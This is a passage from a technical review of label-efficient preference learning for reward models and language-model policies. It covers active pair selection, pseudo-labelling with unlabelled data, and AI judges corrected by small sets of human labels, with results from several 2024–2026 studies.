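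All the choices came from a gold reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Each choice was sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the same model was used to calculate the final win rates. The team used a model much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be about as complex as people's. But the errors in its choices match the learner's assumptions exactly, and any gains a policy made by exploiting the gold model's flaws would count fully towards its win rate.

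### A fixed dataset from thirty models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested ways of selecting which pairs of answers to label. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 heads estimated each answer's reward and an uncertainty range around it. A selection rule then picked one pair per prompt, and an AI judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, labelled it. The team used the finished dataset to train a policy by DPO and, separately, a new reward model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

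They compared these rules, among others:

- Random picks any two answers.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability has the widest range of uncertainty, regardless of quality.
- DTS draws a plausible reward for every answer from its range and takes the best answer, then does the same again for the second answer.
- DRTS takes the best answer in one such draw and the worst in another.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest win probability when one answer gets the top of its range and the other gets the bottom.
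- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and takes the best and the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's is better. It needs no judge.

The table shows the judge's average score for the preferred and the rejected answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gains over the starting model. The policy gain is an average over four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model gain is measured on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat policy differences below 0.008 and reward model differences below 0.02 as noise.

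| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

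Policies trained on pairs selected by uncertainty alone improved about a third as much as those trained on random pairs. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict because they are sometimes good and often bad. Even the preferred answers in its pairs were mediocre. DTS found excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good, which left the policy little contrast to learn from. The rules designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality did far better than both.

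Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Random pairs also worked well for reward models, so Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than large gaps when training them.

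The advantage for policies held on three other sets of prompts, but it depended on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO with a different loss, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. But random pairs needed the large dataset to gain that much. The advantage for reward models is small. DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 0.02 to 0.06 on all four sets of prompts, but in repeat runs with five random seeds its average gain was 0.282, almost the same as the single random-pair result in the table.

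Selection saves labels but not computation, since the 30 models must answer every prompt before a rule can choose between their answers. The team estimates that this took 600 GPU-hours, or about 36 seconds per prompt. This adds little to the expense of labelling by a specialist, but a significant amount if an AI judge does the labelling.

### Strong and weak answers without a judge

DeltaQwen comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is very good. In one experiment, DPO trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on pairs whose preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on Tülu 3, a public preference dataset whose preferred answers came from much stronger models. In another experiment, preferred answers from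 a small Llama model raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at it than the policy. Imitating the Llama model probably would not have produced this gain, but the DPO loss rewards moving away from the rejected answer as well as towards the preferred one, so the policy can learn to give better answers than either.

In Melikidze and colleagues' table, this method produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. They attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. A reward model could fit these labels just by recognising which Qwen model wrote an answer, and would then have little basis for judging answers from other sources. The lack of variety also seems to affect some policies, because DeltaQwen fell behind random pairs when the team replaced DPO with SimPO or IPO,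 two related methods. The method is therefore an easy source of DPO training data for common tasks, but a poor substitute for labels for training a reward model.

### Why uncertainty helped in one study and not the other

Using uncertainty to choose comparisons helped Asghari and colleagues at DeepMind a lot, but it hurt results for Melikidze and colleagues at ETH Zurich. An obvious explanation is that the DeepMind team kept collecting labels on the current policy's own responses, while the ETH Zurich team built a fixed dataset from other models' answers.

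*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this. The researchers trained policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which takes its comparisons from the current policy. Their active rule keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the greatest difference in implicit reward. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The clearest benefit of active selection was that it prevented collapse. With random pairs, some runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model collapsed, which lowered the average score on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. The difference was much smaller with stronger starting models.

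Fresh responses from a single policy are therefore not enough to make active selection worthwhile. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and their experiment was not a direct test of selection by uncertainty about the reward. The rule used no ensemble, and its final step selected responses that the policy rated far apart, whether or not those ratings were reliable.

The pool of candidates explains part of InfoMax's failure. Among 30 very different models, the least predictable answers came from weak ones. The DeepMind team's 16 candidates all came from one policy, so the most uncertain pair was unlikely to be much worse than the others. The pool also explains why looking for large gaps worked so well. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS's gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was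 0.090. They did not try InfoMax on these smaller pools, so its dependence on the pool is an inference.

The choice of which pairs to label probably depends most on what the labels are for. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so each pair needs both an informative label and answers that are useful to learn from. Labelling two mediocre answers may be informative if nobody knows which is better, but they give the policy little worth copying. A reward model needs only the informative label. This fits the InfoMax results, where policies trained on the selected pairs did much worse than those trained on random pairs on every set of prompts, while reward models did about as well or slightly better on three of the four sets.

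The DeepMind algorithm largely separates the two roles. It labels the pair it is most uncertain about, then also trains the policy on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. This lets the policy also learn from large gaps in quality without using labels on them. Updating the policy directly from the choices, with no reward model, gave results only somewhat better than offline training.

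A direct test would be to train policies by reinforcement learning, using reward models fitted to each of Melikidze and colleagues' datasets. They evaluated those reward models only on RewardBench 2, and Malik and colleagues found that such scores predict little about the policy that PPO will produce. The studies' uncertainty estimates could also differ in quality. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, concludes that most earlier work should have started from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Melikidze and colleagues did start from one, so this weakness can't explain their result, but they kept its main network frozen, while the DeepMind team kept training theirs.

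### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

The most uncertain pair may have no bearing on how the policy should change, even when the labels are used to train a reward model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove this for a group of algorithms that favour responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high. Suppose one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0, and nobody has yet compared the good response with the bad ones. The algorithm measures uncertainty relative to the good response, so both bad ones look promising. The policy then produces the bad ones, and the labeller compares them with each other. Those labels show that the two are equally good, but not that both are worse than the third.

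The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying clearly worse than the best one for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Comparing every new response with one from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem, because the new response nearly always wins if the starting policy is poor, and the label then carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison improves along with the policy. They prove that the total loss then no longer grows exponentially with R/β, but the proof covers only a fixed list of responses to a single prompt.

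### Spreading the questions out

A rule that scores each pair separately can choose 64 pairs that all ask nearly the same thing. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, avoid this with a method from the statistics of experimental design, which scores the whole set of comparisons together. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a weighted sum of features. If d is the difference between two responses' features, and p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, the comparison contributes

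p(1 − p) d dᵀ

to a matrix called the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels will determine the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for even odds, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength. The factor d dᵀ favours responses with very different features.

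Their rule selects the set of comparisons that gives the summed matrix the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the comparisons cover all the features. In Zhu and colleagues' example with long and short answers, 99 of 100 comparisons might test the value of a source and one might test length. The determinant would then be proportional to 99 × 1 = 99. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the rule would have selected many more comparisons that test length.

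Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, using responses from three language models to two sets of prompts and labels from gold reward models. In each round they labelled between 125 and 1,000 pairs and retrained the reward model. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the Fisher-information rule, or by a variant that takes earlier labels into account, ranked responses most accurately, gave the best results in best-of-500 sampling and varied less between runs. Smaller rounds with more frequent retraining helped these two rules. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped in most cases, although people may find such pairs harder to judge, for example a good recipe against a good poem.

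This rule conflicts with gap-seeking rules such as DRTS, which deliberately pairs strong responses with weak ones. For DPO, a lopsided pair is useful as a clear example even if its label was predictable. It is harder to explain why such pairs did not hurt Melikidze and colleagues' reward models. Perhaps the judge made fewer mistakes on them, an effect the formula ignores because it assumes the Bradley–Terry model is exact. The formula also relies on a local approximation around the current weights, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the subject, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

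### Sixty questions and a real crowd

Active selection should matter most when there are only a few dozen labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a budget of 60 comparisons, plus eight to start with, on 12 simulated control tasks such as walking and twirling a pen. Its method replaces the ensemble with a probability distribution over the reward model's weights. A full distribution would be too large to compute, so the method records how the weights move during a short initial training run and keeps the 200 directions with the most movement. An extended Kalman filter maintains a best estimate and a margin of error in those directions and updates both after every label. The method can then draw 100 plausible reward models from the distribution and select the pair with the greatest information gain for labelling.

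This took about a fifth of the time of an ensemble of five networks and predicted the simulated preferences better. On a measure of how quickly predictions improved, choosing pairs actively instead of at random raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 but the new method's by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. With active selection, the new method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so it must have been ahead of the actively trained ensemble even with random pairs. Learning more from each label therefore helped more here than choosing which pairs to label.

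Zhou and Biyik also tested five methods on crowdsourced labels from real people. None did better with active selection than with random pairs, and none predicted the labels well. They suggest that the labellers wanted different things, while each method tries to find one reward for everybody. If so, some pairs look uncertain because people disagree about them, and more labels would not settle them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes choosing labellers as well as comparisons, and describes models that estimate how consistently each person follows the shared reward. This would help when labellers are careless, but not when careful labellers disagree.

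## Can a small set of labels be stretched with unlabelled data?

Unlabelled responses can improve a reward model trained on a small set of labels, but they don't themselves show what people want. The extra accuracy has to come from something else, such as patterns a model learned in pretraining or an assumption the developer adds. In the two language-model experiments that allow a direct comparison, adding unlabelled responses worked about as well as having roughly two to five times as many labels.

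Generating responses with a language model takes little effort, so a project with few labels can still have many unlabelled pairs. Several methods use a model to label these pairs and then train on the resulting labels, called pseudo-labels.

### Self-training

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied a long-established method to reward models for language:

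1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs.
2. Use it to predict the better response in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the predictions with a probability of at least 80% and treat them as labels.
4. Train the original language model again, on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new reward model.

Without the filter in step 3, training would mostly reproduce the model's existing predictions. Suppose the model gives response A a 60% chance of being better. If the pseudo-label is also 60%, training changes nothing. If the pseudo-label is simply "A", training pushes the 60% towards 100%, so the model makes the same choice with more confidence. He et al. therefore expect no improvement from keeping every pseudo-label.

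Confident predictions are more often right, and retraining on them can also teach the model something new. Suppose the model has learned from the real labels that answers with sources are better. It will be confident about pairs in which only one answer cites a source. If the answers with sources also tend to get dates right, retraining can teach the model to score correct dates higher, which helps with pairs where neither answer has a source. Mistakes spread in the same way, so if the model happened to learn from the labels that longer answers are better, retraining would teach it to give higher scores to whatever else long answers have in common.

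He and colleagues tested the method on about 700,000 comparisons, with most of the labels hidden. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.8% after training on 43,750 real labels and 84.2% after three rounds of self-training. Without self-training, it scored 83.7% with 175,000 real labels and 86.2% with all the labels. Self-training therefore improved this model about as much as quadrupling the number of real labels. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 52.4% after training on 175,000 labels and 62.5% after self-training, compared with 65.8% with all the labels.

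On a set of difficult chat questions that tend to favour simpler answers, self-training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 41% to 59% but left the Gemma model's at 36%. Training the Gemma model on all the real labels raised its accuracy only to 37.5%, so its small size may have been the main problem.

These experiments started with far more labels than many projects have. He et al. warn that a model trained on too few labels may assign poor pseudo-labels and then train on its own errors. In experiments by Gao et al., reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so their pseudo-labels would be of little use for self-training.

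### Single responses

Self-training needs pairs of responses, but many organisations have only one response to each prompt, as in data collected for supervised fine-tuning. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label such a response as good if its reward is above a threshold and bad if it is below. Their method, SSPO, defines the reward as the response's average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by a constant. To set the threshold, it estimates how rewards are distributed among the chosen and the rejected responses in the labelled pairs, then finds the value that would misclassify the fewest responses.

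Training then raises the winners' rewards and lowers the losers' rewards relative to the threshold, which the method keeps updating. At first, only the real labels affect training. Their weight then falls towards their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses.

With those quantities, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SSPO reached a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and corrects for response length. DPO reached 17.0% with the same 611 labels, and the best competing method reached 18.2%, or 19.1% with 6,113 labels. The advantage depended on the model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 611 labels, SSPO scored 14.8% and the self-training method of He and colleagues scored 14.9%. With 6,113 labels, SSPO scored 20.7% and the best alternative 16.7%.

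Some of SSPO's gain over DPO may come from imitating good text rather than from getting more out of the labels. DPO trained only on the labelled pairs, while SSPO also trained on thousands of unlabelled answers. In one example, SSPO's policy explained how to sew on a button in the same step-by-step format as an unlabelled answer to a similar question.

A test on an artificial task, preferring the shortest word in a list over the longest, also suggests that some of the gain has little to do with the labels. Lee and colleagues swapped half of the labels, so the labels no longer indicated which word was preferred. SSPO still scored 75.7% with 10 labelled pairs, but its score fell to 56.3% with 100.

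They also prove that, under certain demanding conditions, a threshold exists that separates all the winners in the labelled data from all the losers. For 611 pairs, if the rewards of winners and losers follow bell curves of equal width, a 95% guarantee requires the two averages to be about nine standard deviations apart. Early in training the two groups overlapped considerably, so in practice the method relies on pseudo-labels that are often but not always right.

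### A threshold for each person

A threshold is useful only if scores for different prompts are comparable, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this. In an example from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the good and bad answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would label both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad.

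PerSPL corrects this by adding a penalty to the loss:

((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)².

The penalty pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. In the example, with perfect centring, the two answers in each pair would score 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of zero would label all four correctly.

PerSPL also learns a separate threshold for each person. It uses that person's labelled pairs to fit a curve that converts a response's score into the chance that the person would choose it. The curve never falls as the score rises. If the confidence limit is 80%, responses above 80% count as good, those below 20% count as bad, and the method ignores the rest. The same response can therefore count as good for one person and bad for another. The method then retrains the reward model on both kinds of label and repeats the process.

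In one test, 20 people had each labelled 100 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Adding unlabelled summaries lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 63.7% without centring, but raised it from 69.4% to 70.7% with centring. The best competing method, which used no unlabelled data, scored 70.0%. For people who joined after the main training and had 50 labels each, unlabelled data raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

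The second test with real people used chatbot conversations. PerSPL scored 83.0% for 19 people with 25 labels each, and the best competing method scored 81.3%. But PerSPL uses the internal features of Skywork, a reward model already trained on other people's preferences. Skywork alone scored 80.3% without any labels from these 19 people, so most of the accuracy came from earlier feedback.

Unlabelled responses also help more when they resemble the labelled ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated people, each with 45 labels in the main experiments, and flipped a fifth of the labels. Training on labels alone gave 81.5% accuracy. Adding unlabelled responses from the same language models as the labelled ones raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while adding responses from two other models raised it by only 0.7 points.

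### Reading preferences from internal states

A language model may represent the difference between good and bad answers internally even if it can't report that difference when asked. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use this internal information to extend up to 500 labels to 50,000 pairs. They run each labelled response through the model and record its activations, the numbers the network computes along the way, from the middle layers at the last token. They then train a linear probe, a small classifier that adds up the activations with learned weights and outputs the chance that people chose the response. In each unlabelled pair, the response with the higher probability is labelled as preferred. They use the resulting 50,000 pseudo-labels for standard preference training, such as DPO.

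On HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, the probe agreed with the human labels 57% to 62% of the time, so its labels are quite noisy. Galatolo and Beloucif consider that rate of agreement close to the ceiling because people agreed only about 63% of the time, but a reward model's ceiling can be well above the rate at which people agree.

Even so, they helped when real labels were scarce. With 500 labels for each method, the probe's policy beat one trained directly on those labels in four of five models, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge. For Qwen 3 14B, it won 47.0% of comparisons, lost 28.6% and tied the rest. The policy began to beat the SFT model after about 100 labels. It won or tied 77% of the time with 250 labels and 81% with 500, and further labels for the probe helped less.

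With DPO on HH-RLHF, a policy trained on 1,000 real labels beat the 500-label probe's policy for Gemma 3 4B but did worse for the other four models. With 2,500 real labels, it did better for all five. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a pseudo-label matches a noisy real label with probability q, and the errors are random, it is worth about (2q − 1)² real labels. At q = 0.6 this is 0.04, so 50,000 pseudo-labels are worth about 2,000 real ones. The probe's errors probably follow patterns, so the close match may be partly luck.

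DPO can also allow for these errors through label smoothing, which assumes each label has some chance of being wrong. With this chance set to 40%, close to the probe's real error rate, the smallest model lost to a policy trained on 50,000 real labels 33% of the time, down from 63%, and won 25% of the time, up from 17%.

Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a relative of DPO, as more tolerant of noisy labels. With IPO, policies trained on the probe's labels beat those trained on 50,000 real labels in 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. But policies trained on random labels beat the probe's policies in 12 of the 15, so the IPO results are weak evidence that the probe's labels are good.

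For common preferences, it may be easier to ask a capable model which answer is better. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the preferred answer 90% of the time without any labels, while probes on smaller models reached 75% to 78%. On HH-RLHF, however, the Qwen model did no better than chance. Probes may be more useful for groups whose preferences differ from those used in a model's training. In data from people in many countries, a pretrained model's activations separated chosen from rejected responses, but much of this separation disappeared after its developers tuned it on preferences.

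### Turning a few comparisons into written criteria

A capable model can also turn a few comparisons into written criteria and use them to judge other responses. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Auto-Rubric. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model reads a labelled pair and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The method then checks whether a judge that follows these criteria picks the response people preferred. If not, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

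The method collects criteria from many pairs and keeps a varied subset. It converts each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and chooses the set that maximises

½ log det(I + EᵀE/(ε²n)),

where E holds the lists for n criteria and ε is a constant. Like the determinant in Shen and colleagues' rule for choosing comparisons, this is larger when the items differ from one another. The process stopped after 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the data, because new pairs added almost no variety. The model then organised about 60 criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

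The 1.5% figure thus shows how soon the criteria became repetitive. It doesn't show that more labels would leave the judge's accuracy unchanged.

The judge had most of its accuracy before it was given any labels. The table gives average scores on four reward model benchmarks. The hand-written prompt is a standard prompt for judging chat answers, and ICAI is an earlier method that also derives principles from comparisons.

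| Judge | No criteria | Hand-written prompt | ICAI | Criteria from 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B with their criteria beat a Skywork reward model of the same size, which was trained on 26 million pairs and averaged 82.0. But even without criteria, Qwen3-8B was only 0.2 points behind that model. The 70 labels added 2.8 points, of which a hand-written prompt would have given 0.4. The strongest trained reward model in the comparison, another Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9, higher than any of the judges.

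The gain was larger on RewardBench 2, where the criteria raised Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 80.9%. They raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Seventy comparisons can therefore supply useful criteria to a judge that is already good, but can't make up for a weak one. Qwen3-32B gained 25 points on questions with several equally good answers, by far its largest gain, and less than one point on mathematics.

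Xie and colleagues also used their judge to label training data for a 7-billion-parameter policy. After DPO on these labels, the policy had a win rate of 57.0% on a chat benchmark that corrects for style, compared with 50.3% using labels from a Skywork reward model and 42.8% before training. They took the comparison figures from another paper and did not report results for a policy trained on the same judge's labels when it had no criteria, so it is unclear how much the 70 labels contributed.

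### Giving poor behaviour the lowest reward

Robotics developers can often be sure that some behaviour is bad without asking anyone to compare it. For example, a robot that moves its joints at random will hardly ever walk or open a door. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) uses such behaviour to create pseudo-labels, in a method called Sub-optimal Data Pre-training. The method gives the lowest possible reward to each of 50,000 steps of random behaviour and trains the reward model to predict it. The policy also learns from these steps and then trains briefly, so that people compare new behaviour instead of more random movement when ordinary preference learning begins.

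Muslimani and Taylor added this method to four existing algorithms on nine simulated tasks, with 48 to 7,500 comparisons from a simulated labeller. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. With 100 comparisons on a walking task, it raised the average score of PEBBLE, one of the four algorithms, from 174 to 490 out of 1,000. With 7,500 comparisons on a hammering task, it raised PEBBLE's success rate from 10% to 66%. The original algorithms also had access to the random behaviour, so the benefit came from how the method used it.

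The method also worked with feedback from real people. Sixteen participants compared clips of two balancing tasks, with 40 comparisons per run for one task and 48 for the other. In both tasks, the method did significantly better than PEBBLE alone in final performance or speed of learning.

The method depends on the behaviour being bad. It failed on a running task when Muslimani and Taylor replaced the random steps with steps from a fully trained policy but still gave them the lowest reward. Random behaviour would probably be less useful for language models, because a reward model learns little from random text about choosing between two sensible answers.

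## Can a cheaper judge do the labelling, with people correcting it?

A language model can do most of the labelling if people correct its mistakes. In one experiment, policies trained on a language model's labels, with 6% to 7% replaced by human ones, were at least as good as policies trained on human labels alone. The human labels came from cleaned-up public datasets, so the saving with real annotators may be smaller. Without corrections, adding more labels from the same model helps little because they repeat its biases.

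### Why more labels don't remove a judge's bias

Developers have used language models as labellers since at least 2022. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a language model use it to generate training data, including preference labels. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google replaced human labellers with a language model. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

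A judge's random mistakes make each label less informative but average out over many labels, while a bias remains however many labels are collected. Suppose people have no preference between a short answer and a long one with the same content, so they pick the long one 50% of the time, but the judge picks it 70% of the time. A developer can estimate the judge's rate to within about 3 percentage points from 1,000 of its labels, and to within about 0.3 from 100,000, but can't learn the rate for people from either set.

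Cleaning the labels without outside help doesn't solve this. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o mini, then did five rounds of revising the training set using the model's scores and retraining the model. Its accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

Combining several judges or datasets may not help much either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, many of them labelled by language models, and another on all 39 together. The combined model averaged 68.9% on seven benchmarks, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4%. In a separate test, having several language models vote on which unverified pairs to keep raised the average by only 0.1 points.

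### Which mistakes a few expert labels can fix

Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, prove that cheap labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed, if the cheap judge resembles the expert in certain ways. They call the cheap judge a proxy. For a prompt x, let E(x) be the probabilities that a policy trained on the expert's preferences would give to the possible answers, and let P(x) be the same for the proxy. The proof has three conditions:

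1. There is a number L such that, for any two prompts x and x′, the distance between E(x) and E(x′) is at most L times the distance between P(x) and P(x′).
2. Whatever answer probabilities the expert has for one prompt, the proxy has for some prompt, though perhaps a different one.
3. A small number of coordinates is enough to describe the proxy's answer probabilities for any prompt, and small changes in the coordinates correspond to small changes in the probabilities.

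Under these conditions, a model can learn from the proxy's labels how to reduce a prompt to a few coordinates and how to turn coordinates into answers. The expert's labels are then needed only to train a small adapter between the two parts, which changes the proxy's coordinates for each prompt into the expert's. This takes far fewer expert labels than learning the whole policy from them.

Suppose a clinic wants to answer patients' messages. An experienced doctor labels a few answers and two trainees label many. There are three possible answers, and each person's policy gives the one in the table 90% of the time and each of the other two answers 5%.

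| Message | Doctor | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor complaint | Rest | Appointment | Rest |
| Lasting complaint | Appointment | Emergency | Appointment |
| Obvious emergency | Emergency | Rest | Emergency |
| Emergency with a subtle sign | Emergency | Rest | Rest |

Trainee A is wrong about every message but meets all three conditions. A sorts the messages into the same groups as the doctor and uses the same three sets of probabilities, which two coordinates can describe. L = 1 is enough, because any two different sets are equally far apart. A model can therefore learn from A's labels how to sort the messages, and the doctor only has to show which answer belongs to which group. If the doctor's choices had no noise, six comparisons would be enough, two for each group.

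Trainee B is wrong only about emergencies with a subtle sign, but still fails the first condition. B treats these messages exactly like minor complaints, so the distance between B's answers for the two groups is zero. The distance between the doctor's answers is not zero, so no value of L satisfies the condition. A model can't learn to separate the two groups from B's labels, however many there are, and would have to learn this from the doctor's labels alone.

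Which cases a judge can tell apart may therefore matter more than how often it is right. A presentation of the proof by Zhu and colleagues gives a milder case, where the proxy has the same preferences as the expert but is less decisive. Its log-probabilities are the expert's divided by 5, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so the first condition holds with L = 5.

A developer can't verify the conditions without expert labels, but the conditions can still help them decide whom to hire. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that student doctors would probably group patients as an experienced doctor does, while crowdworkers without medical training would not. They also warn against simply mixing the expert and proxy labels, because the proxy labels are far more numerous and would pull the policy towards the proxy. The conditions are sufficient but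 not necessary. For example, if a pretrained language model already represents the subtle sign that Trainee B misses, a few of the doctor's labels could be enough.

### Finding the labels that look wrong

When people can check only a few labels, it helps to know which ones are probably wrong. RLTHF, which stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, finds them with a reward model. The method of Xu and colleagues has six steps:

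1. Have GPT-4o label every pair, following a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. Train a reward model on a random quarter of the labelled pairs.
3. For each of these pairs, subtract the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one, and sort the pairs by this margin.
4. Trust the labels with large positive margins and reverse those with very negative ones. Then have people label 4% of the quarter, starting with the lowest margins that remain.
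5. Retrain the reward model on the trusted labels and the human labels, counting each human label four times, and return to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, use the reward model to label the whole dataset.

A reward model can reveal mistakes in its own training labels because it has to fit them all with one scoring rule. Suppose GPT-4o picks the more accurate summary in 90 of 100 similar pairs and the less accurate one in the other 10. The reward model will probably learn to score accuracy highly, so the 10 mislabelled pairs will have negative margins, meaning that the summary GPT-4o picked scores lower than the one it rejected.

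This works for mistakes that conflict with most of the other labels. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer summary, the reward model would learn that preference too, so the biased labels would have large positive margins. Xu and colleagues guard against a serious mismatch by asking the user about a sample of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check would probably catch a judge that got the task wrong, but could easily miss a narrower bias.

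On HH-RLHF, the reward model agreed with held-out labels 89.6% of the time when human labels covered 6% of the dataset (about 9,700 labels), compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when human labels covered 7% (about 6,500 labels). Per human label, accuracy rose 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF as when people labelled random pairs, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

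The method needed both the extra weight on human labels and the removal of doubtful ones. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without these two measures, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%. This result fits Zhu and colleagues' warning about mixing a few expert labels with many cheap ones.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies by DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their answers to those of the SFT model:

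| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels as published | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last two rows differ because Xu and colleagues cleaned the human labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the published labels, reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% for HH-RLHF and 20% for TL;DR), and treated the resulting labels as correct. All the human labels used in RLTHF came from this corrected set.

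The 6% to 7% figure is probably too optimistic for real annotators, because the cleaned labels largely follow one reward model's judgments, which another reward model can learn to predict very well. Real people disagree, so their labels are harder to predict. They would probably also make more mistakes than usual on the pairs RLTHF selects, many of which are hard to judge. TL;DR left little room for improvement, because GPT-4o's labels alone produced a policy within 1 point of the one trained on cleaned human labels.

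### Careful labels as examples for the judge

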